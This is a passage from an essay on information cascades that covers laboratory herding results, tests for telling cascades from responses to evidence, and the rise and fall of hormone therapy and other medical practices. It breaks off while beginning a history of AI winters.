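in favour of the project. In a large group, seeing no investors is thus worth almost exactly one discouraging signal, so it nearly cancels her own.

| Group size | Odds after a good signal and no investors | Should invest | Did invest |
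|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.48 to 1 | 100% | 71% |
| 10 | 1.03 to 1 | 100% | 46% |
| 19 | 1.001 to 1 | 100% | 41% |

In the two larger groups, most people with a good signal refused to invest when they saw that nobody else had, which the theory rules out. Refusing would have cost them almost nothing if everyone else had behaved as the theory predicts.

But so many participants mistakenly held back that seeing no investors was weaker evidence than in theory, and participants did not allow for this. Given how often they actually invested when they saw no investors, a good signal should have left them at odds of about 1.6 to 1 in groups of 10 and 1.4 to 1 in groups of 19.

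Participants were slow to join cascades of investment too. When, in theory, they should have invested regardless of their signal, they were willing to do so in 82 percent of cases in groups of 3, 64 percent in groups of 10 and 51 percent in groups of 19. In the larger groups, participants should have invested almost 60 percent of the time overall, but did so no more than 40 percent. They gave too little weight to others' investments and too much to the absence of investments.

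### How a judge should correct the theory

How much evidence a consensus contains is a separate question from how easily it will change. In the simple binary model, a cascade contains little evidence and is easy to overturn. In the laboratory, long cascades also contained little evidence, but participants believed they contained a lot and acted on that belief.

If the doctors' cascade is worth two full signals, like the majorities that March and Ziegelmeyer studied, the odds in favour of the treatment are 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84 percent instead of the model's 75 percent. But if the next doctor sees five adoptions and treats each as an independent signal, she will put the odds at 69 to 1. One discouraging study, as reliable as a private signal, would lower them to 30 to 1 and leave her choice unchanged. It would take four such studies before a discouraging result from her own patients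 could make her hesitate. Real doctors would probably fall somewhere between her and the model's perfect reasoners.

An outsider should therefore expect small shocks to upset young cascades more often than old ones. If an old consensus survives contrary news, that is weaker evidence of its quality than the model implies, because its members may have overestimated how many of their colleagues examined the question independently. Asking them for their estimates would help to show whether they did.

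A single break is also a poor reason to predict a reversal. In the model, with a signal precision of 0.7, a wrong cascade reverses 62 percent of the time after a study as reliable as one private signal. In the laboratory, wrong cascades that broke reversed only about 21 percent of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the laboratory signals were weaker and the breaks came from one person's guess instead of a public study. Neither Goeree and colleagues nor Koessler and colleagues publicly released new evidence during a cascade, so their experiments don't show how people would respond to a trial result that everyone sees at once.

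These effects may differ in size among experts, who have more at stake than students guessing for a dollar and can ask each other for reasons. But experts probably also tend to count copied opinions as independent ones, since participants did so even when they knew exactly how the computers they were watching made their choices.

Finally, an outsider who sees only those who acted should try to find out how many others considered acting. If she cannot, she should not count each silent person as a separate vote against. Even in a large group where everyone follows their own signal until somebody acts, if she does not know how many people have had the chance to act, the fact that nobody has acted is only about as strong as one contrary signal. It is weaker evidence if people with good signals are waiting for someone else to go first.

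## Telling a collapsing cascade from a response to evidence

Unlike an experimenter, an outsider watching a real profession cannot see anyone's private signal, and almost any record of choices is consistent with some cascade explanation.

Goeree and colleagues show this with four people, of whom the first three choose one option and the fourth chooses the other. Suppose three doctors, Ann, Bob and Carol, adopt a treatment in turn, and a fourth, Dan, rejects it. If doctors toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced, this cannot happen, because the first two adoptions start a cascade that Dan would join. But if Bob and Carol would each copy Ann in a tie, they would adopt whatever their own signals were, so Dan learns nothing from their choices. He has only Ann's signal and his own to go on. If his is discouraging, the two signals balance, and rejecting is as good as adopting. The same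 argument works for every possible sequence of choices.

It fails if tied people follow their own signals even occasionally, because Dan's rejection would then contradict the model. But an outsider could still explain the rejection by supposing that Dan made a mistake, knew more than the others or had read a study they had not.

Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares this kind of problem to watching a person and their mirror image move almost together. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Members of a group may likewise act alike because they influence each other or because they are similar people in similar circumstances. For example, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that transplant patients refuse good kidneys because earlier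 patients in the queue refused them. Ten refusals would look the same if the kidney were bad and each patient had found that out separately.

*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) uses the term "spurious herding" for similar decisions by people who face similar problems with similar information. If interest rates rise and investors all sell shares, for example, they may be reacting to the rates without copying each other. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) pointed out that empirical studies had treated clusters of trades as herding, although a common reaction to public announcements could produce the same clusters. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest removing the effect of public news, then looking for any remaining similarity. That similarity could still come from cascades, concern for reputation or the way fund managers are paid, and they doubt that anyone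 can separate these causes without data on what people expect.

A swing can be both a collapsing cascade and a response to evidence, because real evidence can break a cascade. Whether the swing is larger than the evidence warrants is therefore a more useful question than which one it was. Six tests can help answer it, though each can mislead.

### Did the swing follow the evidence or a person?

An outsider can start by listing when each piece of evidence came out, when prominent people spoke and when everyone else changed their minds. Bikhchandani and Sharma say that an investor herds if learning what others decided reverses her own decision. By that definition, anyone who changed her mind before she could have heard of a famous convert was not following that convert. Bikhchandani and Sharma consider deliberate herding on individual shares unlikely because investors rarely learn of each other's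 holdings soon enough to act on them.

People sometimes respond to popularity even when the options differ little in quality. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a study of free software on the website CNET, where a program's downloads dropped steeply as it fell in the popularity ranking. A program presumably gets no worse when it slips one place, so users were probably following each other.

When many groups face similar questions, researchers can also measure how long the first person's influence lasts. Mori, Hino and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of non-self-correcting nature of information cascade*, calculated the correlation between the first choice in a sequence and each later one. If the correlation levels off above zero, the first choice keeps its influence however long the sequence runs, and the majority may stay wrong. They found this for difficult questions in one set of experiments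 and in every case in another. But the method needs many sequences, and there is usually only one to study in a profession.

The timing is hardest to interpret when the convert also presents the new evidence. If a respected cardiologist presents a new trial at a conference and her colleagues change sides the next day, they may be copying her or responding to the trial. A swing that began after the convert spoke is therefore only weak evidence of copying, though one that began earlier is good evidence against it. Agranov and colleagues also found that following a person is not always a mistake.

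### Does the size of the swing match the new evidence?

An outsider can compare the change in the experts' odds with the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. Suppose the typical expert's probability that a technology is dangerous rises from 5 to 20 percent. The odds rise from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75, so the change is justified if the new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. If the outsider estimates that the ratio is between 2 and 3, the experts should have stopped at 10 to 14 percent. A rise from 50 to 80 percent is twice as large in percentage points but requires a ratio of only 4.

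Head counts can greatly exaggerate a change in belief. If a hundred experts all put the danger at 9 percent and each will issue a public warning at 10, very weak evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1.13) is enough to raise the number of warnings from zero to a hundred. Something similar happens when the doctors' cascade reverses. Adoption falls from everybody to nobody, while the odds change by a factor of 12.7. That factor is the product of 2.3 from the discouraging study and 5.4 from the signals of the two doctors who then rejected the treatment. The comparison therefore works much better with stated probabilities than with yes-or-no positions.

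A mismatch does not prove that people copied each other. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Experts who reasoned alone might therefore move too far on a minor study and not far enough on a major one. An informational avalanche also looks too large for its trigger, because it releases evidence that was not public before. Experts who ignored five studies and changed their minds after the sixth will also seem to have overreacted to the sixth, so the outsider should count all the evidence that has appeared since opinion last moved.

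The outsider has to judge the likelihood ratio, and someone who dislikes the experts' new conclusion will be tempted to choose a low one. Writing the ratio down before finding out how far opinion moved would reduce the temptation.

### Did groups that could not watch each other move together?

If people are copying each other, separate groups should often end up in different places, as the online music markets did. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran that experiment with 14,341 participants (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*). They also found that the more strongly earlier choices influenced later ones, the harder it was to predict which songs would succeed. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments of this kind on political opinions, with 4,581 participants (*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*).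 The parties were much further apart when participants could influence each other, but which party took which side differed between groups.

The doctors' example can show how much we learn when separate groups agree. Suppose doctors in two countries cannot see each other's choices, and both countries are in a cascade of adoption at a precision of 0.7. Both then learn of the same discouraging study, which is as reliable as one private signal. If doctors in one country reverse, doctors in the other also reverse only 41 percent of the time. A very strong trial would make both reverse. So when the second country also reverses without having watched the first, the odds that a strong trial rather than a cascade was responsible rise by a factor of about 2.5.

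That is useful but far from decisive, and it depends on the groups really being separate. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, found that a researcher cannot infer a group's influence on its members without knowing beforehand who belongs to which group. Most specialists read the same journals and know of the same famous people, so specialists in two countries may in effect be one group. Neighbouring disciplines with their own journals may be better groups to compare, provided their members understand the evidence.

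Groups can also diverge without any copying. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a country whose residents can invest only at home, while foreigners can invest in either place. When interest rates fall abroad, foreigners buy the country's shares from residents. Each investor may have responded only to her own alternatives, even though it looks as if one herd is buying and another is selling. Similarly, surgeons and physicians might react differently to a trial because they offer different treatments.

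### Do anonymous answers move like public ones?

If experts changed their public position because it became safer to speak candidly, their anonymous answers should have changed earlier or hardly at all. If their public and anonymous answers match both before and after the swing, fear of speaking out probably doesn't explain it. A collapsing cascade still could, because people in a cascade believe what they say.

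Asking people for probabilities, as Çelen and Kariv did in the laboratory, can help distinguish a cascade from a response to evidence. All the doctors in the cascade adopt the treatment, but those with discouraging signals put the chance that it is better at only 57 percent, and those with encouraging signals put it at 88 percent. If they had started at even odds and read a trial with a likelihood ratio of 100, both groups would say about 98 percent or more. Unanimous choices with middling confidence are therefore a sign of a cascade. High confidence does not rule one out, though, because laboratory participants grew more confident as others joined a cascade, even when they had little reason to.

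Low response rates are a more ordinary problem. Manski recommends first working out what a survey shows without any assumptions about the people who did not reply. Suppose 40 percent of the experts reply to each of two surveys, and the share of respondents who call a risk serious rises from 30 to 50 percent. In the first survey, the true share among all the experts could be anywhere from 12 percent, if none of the nonrespondents considered the risk serious, to 72 percent, if all of them did. In the second, it could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. These ranges overlap, so the replies alone do not show that the share rose. That conclusion requires an assumption about the nonrespondents, such as that they resemble those who replied or that their views changed little. Asking the same people both times makes such assumptions easier to defend.

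### Do people give distinct reasons that others can check?

People who saw something for themselves should be able to describe different observations, whereas people who followed someone else in changing their minds tend to cite that person. An outsider can trace each reason to its original source and count the separate sources. For example, ten doctors might cite ten articles that all discuss the same two patients.

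But uniform reasons are a bad sign only if the shared source is weak. When a profession responds to a single excellent trial, everyone should cite that trial. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that even when all the information is public, each person may privately assess its quality. An investor might wonder whether a government has doctored its economic figures, and a doctor might wonder whether a trial's patients resembled her own. So it helps to ask people who cite the same trial what they did to check it. If one reanalysed the data, another examined how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and a third looked for missing results, their agreement is stronger evidence than their identical citations suggest.

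Experts who give different reasons for the same view may still have copied it, since people with different specialities can invent different arguments for it. Reasons that others can check, such as data or a prediction with a date, are harder to invent. They also let an outsider judge the claim directly, so it matters less who copied whom.

### Does the new view last?

If the next minor study sends opinion back to where it was, the swing was probably too large. But if nothing has challenged the new view, the passage of time shows very little. Even surviving contrary evidence is an imperfect sign that the swing was justified, because people may have mistaken copied opinions for independent ones.

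False popularity can also last. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment that inverted the true popularity of songs in an online market with 12,207 participants. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not become real for the market as a whole.

A justified view can also be short-lived. Someone who moves from 50 to 75 percent confidence after a modest trial, then back to 50 after an equally strong contrary trial, has made no mistake. A reader who has to act before seeing whether the new opinion lasts can ask the experts what finding would change their minds back, and judge whether a finding of that size would justify the reversal.

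### The excess-movement test

People who overreact to each piece of news tend to repeatedly correct themselves. Their stated probabilities then show *excess movement*, which means they go back and forth more than the evidence gained can justify on average. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) devised a way to detect excess movement without knowing what the evidence was.

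Total movement is the sum of the squared changes in a stated probability. If the probability is b, its uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and states the probability that both will be heads. Her estimate starts at 25 percent, where the uncertainty is 3/16. Half the time the first toss is tails and her estimate drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50 percent and then goes to either 0 or 100, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, the same as the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

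This works because a rational forecaster cannot expect her own probability to rise or to fall. If she did, she should already have changed it. When she moves from b to c, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

(2b − 1)(b − c).

Since c is equal to b on average, this difference is zero on average.

Now suppose a forecaster gives a claim probabilities of 5, 20, 10 and 25 percent in four successive years.

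| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Movement minus fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 0.0225 | −0.1125 | 0.135 |
| 20% to 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0700 | −0.060 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.0225 | −0.0975 | 0.120 |
| Total | 0.055 | −0.14 | 0.195 |

A rational forecaster could move from 5 percent to 20, then to 10, then to 25 almost 9 percent of the time, even though she changes her mind three times and ends up less certain than when she began. Her next forecast must on average equal her current one, so she can rise from 5 to 20 at most one time in four. She can then fall to 10 up to eight times in nine, if the ninth time she learns that the claim is true. From 10 she can rise to 25 up to two times in five. Multiplying these gives 0.089.

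Other rational forecasters offset her excess. For each one who rises from 5 to 20 percent, with an excess of 0.135, three might fall from 5 percent to zero, each with an excess of −0.045. An outsider who studies only the series that rose, perhaps because they made the news, will miss the three that fell.

In their 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin prove a limit on how much one rational series can move. By this limit, an outsider can reject rationality with 95 percent confidence if a series that starts at 5 percent has a movement of at least 0.95, 17 times the movement in the example. Averaging over many series is far more powerful, because chance excesses cancel. As a rule of thumb, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 55 series like the example. The series should also concern different questions as far as possible, because 55 experts who react to the same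 news about one question are closer to one series than to 55.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They allowed for the fact that people forecasting the same event share news. Total movement in the forecasts was 20 percent higher than the fall in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, so excess movement seems to be a lasting trait. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5 percent too much.

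Copying causes excess movement when people count copied opinions as independent, become too confident and later have to lower their confidence. But overreacting to one's own evidence, or giving too little weight to what one already knew, also causes excess movement, so it does not show that people copied each other. A cascade can also occur without excess movement. In a perfectly rational cascade, everyone ignores some signals but responds correctly to the rest, and a forecaster who does this passes the test for excess movement.

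The data can also create false alarms, because random error in the answers and surveying different people each year both add movement. If each reported probability is off by about 5 percentage points, each change gains about 0.005 in excess movement on average. For predictions of when something will happen, the test also requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was about the date, because her expected date can swing back and forth by decades without being irrational.

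### What each explanation predicts

The results of the six tests overlap, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. For example, people who follow a convert will usually cite her too. The tests of separate groups and checkable reasons are the most useful for distinguishing a cascade from a response to strong evidence, while anonymous answers mainly show whether people are saying what they believe. The table gives the typical pattern for each explanation, but more than one explanation may apply to a real swing.

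| Test | Strong new evidence | Collapsing cascade | Informational avalanche | Candour becomes safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the swing follows | The evidence, even among people who have not heard of a convert | A small public event or a prominent person | A small event, then many disclosures | A fall in the penalty for speaking |
| Size of the swing | Matches the new public evidence | Choices change far more than the new evidence warrants | Too large for the trigger, but not for all the evidence released | Public statements change with little or no new evidence |
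| Separate groups | Move together | Often diverge | Move together if the trigger reaches them all and they hold similar evidence | Move only where the penalty has fallen |
| Anonymous answers | Move with public ones | Move with public ones, often with middling confidence | Show some lost confidence before the swing, then move with public ones | Changed earlier, or hardly change |
| Reasons | The same strong source, which several people have checked | The same minor event or convert | Many separate observations, some older than the trigger | Views that people already held privately |
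| Lasting | Until comparably strong evidence contradicts it | Easily reversed, unless people overestimate the new consensus | Survives small shocks | As long as speaking remains safe |

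## Medical practices dropped after one large trial

Medicine is a good field for trying the six tests because trials have publication dates and pharmacies count prescriptions. In July 2002, one trial turned many American doctors against a treatment that about 15 million women a year were taking. Its use has been rising again since 2023.

### What hormone therapy rested on

Hormone therapy replaces some of the estrogen that the ovaries stop making at menopause. Women who still have a uterus also take a progestin, because estrogen alone can cause cancer of the uterine lining. The treatment relieves hot flashes and night sweats. Before 2002, according to the review *Overview of Aging, Skin Health, Estrogen, Menopause and HRT*, doctors also prescribed it to prevent heart disease, osteoporosis and cognitive decline, often to women without significant symptoms and sometimes for decades. *National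 use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004) reports that annual US prescriptions rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999, then held steady until June 2002. More than a third of the patients were over 60.

The case that hormones protect the heart rested on cholesterol measurements, primate experiments and many observational studies, in which hormone users had 40 to 50 percent less coronary heart disease than other women. But in such studies the women and their doctors decide who takes hormones. If healthier women are more likely to take them, hormones seem more protective than they are. Dozens of studies can share this bias, so their agreement adds little evidence.

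A doctor who prescribed hormones in 2001 may have read the studies, followed a guideline that relied on them, or copied her colleagues. Prescription counts don't distinguish between these reasons.

### The trial that stopped early

*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported on a trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 at 40 American centres. The women were randomly assigned to take a daily tablet of estrogen and progestin (8,506 women) or a placebo (8,102). The investigators had planned to follow them for eight and a half years but stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years, because the evidence that the treatment increased breast cancer had crossed a limit set in advance and the overall risks outweighed the benefits.

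The hazard ratio in the table is roughly the rate of an event among women on hormones divided by the rate among women on placebo. The last two columns give the number of women per 10,000 affected each year.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Hormones | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 37 | 30 |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 29 | 21 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 16 | 8 |
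| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 38 | 30 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 10 | 16 |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 10 | 15 |
| Death from any cause | 0.98 (0.82–1.18) | 52 | 53 |

The hormones caused 19 extra serious events per 10,000 women a year, counting only each woman's first, or about one for every hundred women over the trial. The Writing Group concluded that nobody should start or continue this regimen to prevent coronary heart disease. Its tally of risks and benefits left out relief from hot flashes, which the trial was not designed to assess.

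### How far prescriptions fell

Prescriptions fell month after month from July 2002. In the first half of 2003, doctors prescribed 66 percent less Prempro, the tablet used in the trial, than a year earlier. Prescriptions of Premarin, which contains estrogen alone, fell by 33 percent, although a separate trial of estrogen alone was still running. Prescriptions of vaginal products rose slightly. *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* projected 57 million prescriptions for 2003 at that rate, so the first year's decline roughly reversed the growth of the late 1990s.

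The drop in use looks like a response to evidence, because use was steady until the trial came out and then fell most for the product the trial had tested. It doesn't look like doctors abandoning a view they had only pretended to hold, since a woman who leaves a prescription unfilled has no colleagues to please. Everybody cited the same source, as one would expect after a strong trial. Falls in other countries add little further evidence, because doctors there could read the same paper.

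A likelihood ratio can roughly check the size of the swing. The trial's result is about 80 million times as probable if hormones have no effect on coronary disease as it is if they cut it by 40 percent. The ratio is still almost 300 with the wider interval that the Writing Group gave to allow for its repeated looks at the data. Even with that lower ratio, a doctor who considered only these two possibilities and had been 95 percent sure of the 40 percent reduction should have dropped to about 6 percent. That was more than enough to end the use of hormones to protect the heart, at least in women like those in the trial.

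But the women in the trial were 63 on average, and only a third were in their fifties. The result was much weaker evidence about a 51-year-old kept awake by hot flashes. Some readers applied it to such women anyway. Huffman, in *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, advised them to learn other ways to treat the symptoms of menopause as well as to prevent heart disease.

### Why the 1998 trial changed less

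Four years earlier, the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS) had tested the same regimen against placebo in 2,763 women. It found no overall effect on coronary disease and an apparent increase in the first year. *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates* reports that use of combined therapy among white women aged 50 and over in Marin County, California, was flat from 1995 to 1998 and fell 14 percent from 1998 to 2001. It fell 57 percent between 2002 and a survey in 2006 and 2007.

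A blinded randomised trial should have been more than enough to break a fragile cascade, so the weak response to HERS is some evidence that the consensus was not a cascade. The evidence isn't strong, because broken cascades often re-form. Doctors also had a reason to set HERS aside, since every woman in it already had heart disease. Some investigators then reanalysed their observational data and found early harm in women with previous heart disease but not in apparently healthy women, which encouraged the idea that women without heart disease were safe.

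The 2002 trial undermined that idea. Its hazard ratio for coronary disease was 1.28 both in women who had already had a heart attack or an operation to restore blood flow to the heart and in women who had not. The exact match is partly luck, because the first group had only 35 coronary events, but there was no sign that healthy women were exempt from the added risk.

Publicity is another possible explanation for the difference, since the 2002 result received far more of it. It could well explain the speed of the fall and some of the drop in Premarin, but a general scare about hormones doesn't easily explain why use of the tested tablet fell twice as much as use of Premarin. The contrast was even larger in Marin County, where use of estrogen alone fell 15 percent between 1995 and 2006, while use of the combination fell 59 percent.

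### The twenty years after the collapse

The long decline that followed is harder to defend than the collapse. In *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women*, Yang and Toriola (2024) analysed ten rounds of a national health survey and found that the share of postmenopausal women using hormones fell from 26.9 percent in 1999 to 4.7 percent in 2020, according to the medical news site Healio (2024). The largest declines were among women aged 52 to 65.

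Mayo Clinic's *Hormone therapy use for menopause declines despite proven benefits, study finds* describes a decline that continued long after the trial's results were widely known. Among women aged 40 and over, the share who filled at least 180 days of hormone therapy prescriptions in a year fell from 4.4 percent in 2007 to 1.7 percent in 2023.

Over those years, the evidence about younger women became, if anything, more reassuring. The estrogen-alone trial ended in 2004 with no significant increase in coronary disease, but with more strokes. Researchers who split the results by age then proposed what *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* calls the timing hypothesis, that women who start hormone therapy near menopause face different risks from those who start many years later.

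A subgroup finding that turns up after a disappointing result deserves suspicion. In 2002 the Writing Group looked for differences by age in the effects on heart disease, stroke and breast cancer and reported none worth noting. But *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* points out that the investigators had raised the question of age in print before they had any results, so the idea was not purely an afterthought. Perrone (2025), in *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*, describes a reanalysis published in September 2025 that found no increase in heart problems among women in their fifties and a clear increase among women in their seventies. The data for women in their sixties were inconclusive.

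When hormone prescribing falls for two decades without enough new evidence to explain it, copying may well be part of the cause. A young doctor who never sees a senior colleague prescribe hormones learns to avoid them without knowing the reason. Mayo Clinic researchers blame misconceptions about risk, patients' worries and clinicians' limited training in menopause, all of which are consistent with copying.

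A simpler explanation also fits. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, put its most prominent kind of warning on all estrogen products. The president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists told Perrone that he could counsel a patient for half an hour and the label would still frighten her. Patients probably took the warning as new evidence, though it restated a trial that their doctors had already taken into account. Liability would also discourage doctors from prescribing estrogen, because a patient who has a stroke on a drug with such a warning has an obvious grievance, while one who endures hot flashes seldom sues. The prescription studies do not measure this effect. Payment seems the least promising explanation, at least for the collapse, which began when the trial was published and affected some products much more than others.

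### The 2025 decision and the return to hormones

In November 2025 HHS, the US health department, announced that the FDA would remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings. The FDA has approved new labels for the first six products and says 29 companies have proposed changes. On 30 October 2026 it revised the labels of three more products, all patches, but warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on those labels, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

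The announcement gave a slanted history, attributing the fall in use to the boxed warnings and a "statistically non-significant" rise in breast cancer. But prescriptions began to fall in July 2002, before the warnings existed. *Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap in hormone replacement therapy usage* cites pharmacy records showing a drop within three months of the trial's publication. The ordinary confidence interval for breast cancer just touched 1.00, but the weighted test the investigators had chosen in advance to monitor the trial was highly significant. The announcement also left out the strokes and blood clots found in the same trial.

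HHS also said that hormones may cut cardiovascular disease by as much as 50 percent, very close to the figure that observational studies suggested before 2002. The law firm Manatt notes in *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* that none of the studies cited for removing the warnings was a large, randomised, placebo-controlled trial. Instead of convening its standing advisers, the FDA invited a dozen experts, and Perrone reports that they overwhelmingly favoured the treatment. Their agreement is weak evidence, since the agency could have predicted it. The view of JoAnn Manson of Harvard, one of the experts behind the original research, is more informative. She welcomed the removal of the warning but thought the evidence for broad health benefits was less conclusive than the FDA's commissioner had suggested.

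Hormone use had started to rise well before any of this. Bartelt, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Hormone Therapy Use Nearly Doubled Since 2017*, examined the records of 163 million adult women in outpatient care. About 1.7 percent were using hormones in January 2017 and 3.6 percent in April 2026, with almost all of the rise after 2022. Among women aged 45 to 54, the rate rose from 24 to 68 per thousand. These figures include vaginal and progestin-only products and count women with less than six months of prescriptions, which may be why they rose in 2023, when Mayo Clinic's were at their lowest.

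Until the end of 2024, gynaecology patients at Johns Hopkins received between 18 and 28 hormone therapy orders per thousand patients each quarter. The rate reached 50 during 2025 and 61 in early 2026, according to *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy* (Sarnak, 2026). By September 2026, the FDA was working with manufacturers to relieve a shortage of menopause patches, according to *Surging demand for menopause patches prompts FDA action* (Miller, 2026).

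This second swing does worse on the timing test than the first because no single trial set it off, and Sarnak thinks coverage of menopause in social and traditional media contributed. But use was so low by 2022 that a rise was reasonable given what researchers had already found since 2002.

The first collapse did not go too far in rejecting hormones for preventing heart disease, and that rejection has lasted. Bartelt and colleagues note that in 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that issues national guidance, still advised against using hormones to prevent chronic disease. The collapse probably did go too far in rejecting hormones for treating symptoms in women near menopause, though the slow decline afterwards seems to have done more of the damage than the drop in the first year.

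The breast cancer finding partly justified the swing against hormones. According to the encyclopedia article *Women's Health Initiative*, a follow-up published in 2020 found that the added risk had persisted, and a younger woman's lower risk of heart disease does not remove it. In the original data, however, the hazard ratio was only 1.06 among women who had never taken hormones before the trial, compared with 2.13 among those who had taken them for less than five years. A woman with severe symptoms might reasonably accept a risk of that size, but one who takes hormones only to protect her heart would be accepting it for a benefit that the trial did not find.

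### One practice that ended quickly and one that did not

In the 1980s cardiologists gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared such drugs with placebo, more patients died on two of them, encainide and flecainide. The investigators stopped that part of the trial in 1989, and use of both drugs fell sharply. Nearly everyone had relied on the same plausible inference, that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths, so one good test of it was enough to overturn the consensus.

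Tight glucose control means giving intensive-care patients enough insulin to keep their blood sugar close to normal. In 2001 a trial at one Belgian hospital found that it saved lives, and many hospitals adopted it. In 2009 NICE-SUGAR, a much larger trial in several countries, found that it led to more deaths than a looser target did, but this time practice changed slowly.

| Test | Heart-rhythm drugs after CAST | Tight glucose control after NICE-SUGAR |
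|---|---|---|
| What the change followed | The trial | The trial, but with a long lag |
| Size of the change | Large, as the evidence warranted | Smaller at first than the evidence warranted |
| Separate groups | Little to learn, since all read the same trial | Little to learn, for the same reason |
| Private opinions | No obvious reason to hide them | Doubters could simply follow the unit's routine |
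| Reasons | A count of deaths | Two randomised trials that disagreed |
| Lasting | Doctors still avoid these drugs after a heart attack | Looser targets are now standard |

The disagreement between the two glucose trials gave doctors a respectable reason to wait. Habit probably mattered too. A cardiologist can drop a pill just by no longer prescribing it, but an intensive-care unit has to rewrite a procedure that its nurses carry out around the clock.

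This fits poorly with one prediction of cascade theory. Bikhchandani, Chandra and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Iatroepidemics and Quakeries* (2001) that doctors can get stuck on the wrong treatment when they choose between a few options, but not when they choose a dose. A glucose target is a number, like a dose, so it should have drifted upwards easily. Perhaps it didn't because a written procedure turns the number into a yes-or-no choice.

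### Were surgical fads cascades?

The theorists' favourite medical example, the routine removal of children's tonsils, involves no famous trial. In a 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues cited it as the chief example of operations that had come and gone in popularity. For decades surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children, mostly without need, and some of the children died. No controlled study had supported the operation when it spread. Most doctors cannot keep up with the latest research, so when in doubt they may imitate other doctors. The paper therefore suggests that a doctor who gives a second opinion should perhaps not hear the first.

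The best evidence for a cascade is that similar places removed tonsils at very different rates. In England in 1938, some regions did so at half the national rate and others at three times that rate, and the only explanation investigators could find was "medical opinion". Around 1970, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. According to the 2001 paper, a person's chance of having the operation ranged from 7 to 70 percent across similar towns in Vermont.

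Researchers have found large regional differences in medical care even in Canada, where everybody has insurance, and in Britain, where the state provides much of the care, so the money surgeons earn by operating probably isn't the whole explanation. In a Los Angeles study that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, illness, income and the supply of doctors accounted for between 9 and 43 percent of the variation in most operations. The rest is not all copying, because doctors in one town may also share a teacher, or a hospital with beds to fill. The 2001 paper treats this unexplained variation as an upper bound on the effect of local practice style.

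Liability could also sustain a local habit, since a surgeon who does what her colleagues do is easier to defend in court. Surgeons would then be copying each other for legal protection, which is herding but not an information cascade. The 2001 paper argues that a mistaken cascade can survive even when the law penalises the treatment. That may be true, but it makes the two explanations harder to tell apart.

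The cascade account is weakest at explaining how tonsillectomy declined. An English medical panel called the operation a "routine prophylactic ritual", and researchers had documented the unexplained regional differences in its use by 1938, yet American surgeons were still removing tonsils in large numbers thirty years later. The use of hormone therapy also fell little after a randomised trial of 2,763 women. Both cases count against Bikhchandani and colleagues' claim that even small studies can overthrow a long-standing medical cascade.

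## AI winters and hype cycles

Small studies rarely ended long-standing medical practices. Artificial intelligence seems to offer better examples of small shocks with large effects, because popular histories often trace an *AI winter*, a period when money and interest leave the field, to a single publication. Two commissioned reports and one book of mathematics have been blamed this way, but in two of the three cases much of the money had gone before the publication appeared. This counts against the idea that each publication broke a fragile cascade, in which people had mostly been following one another.

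### Machine translation and the 1966 report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating a few selected Russian sentences into readable English. Over the next decade the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA funded research in the hope of translating any scientific text this way. Hutchins (2014) describes growing disillusion as researchers ran into "semantic barriers" they saw no simple way around. In 1964, at the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences set up an advisory committee, ALPAC, to judge the results.

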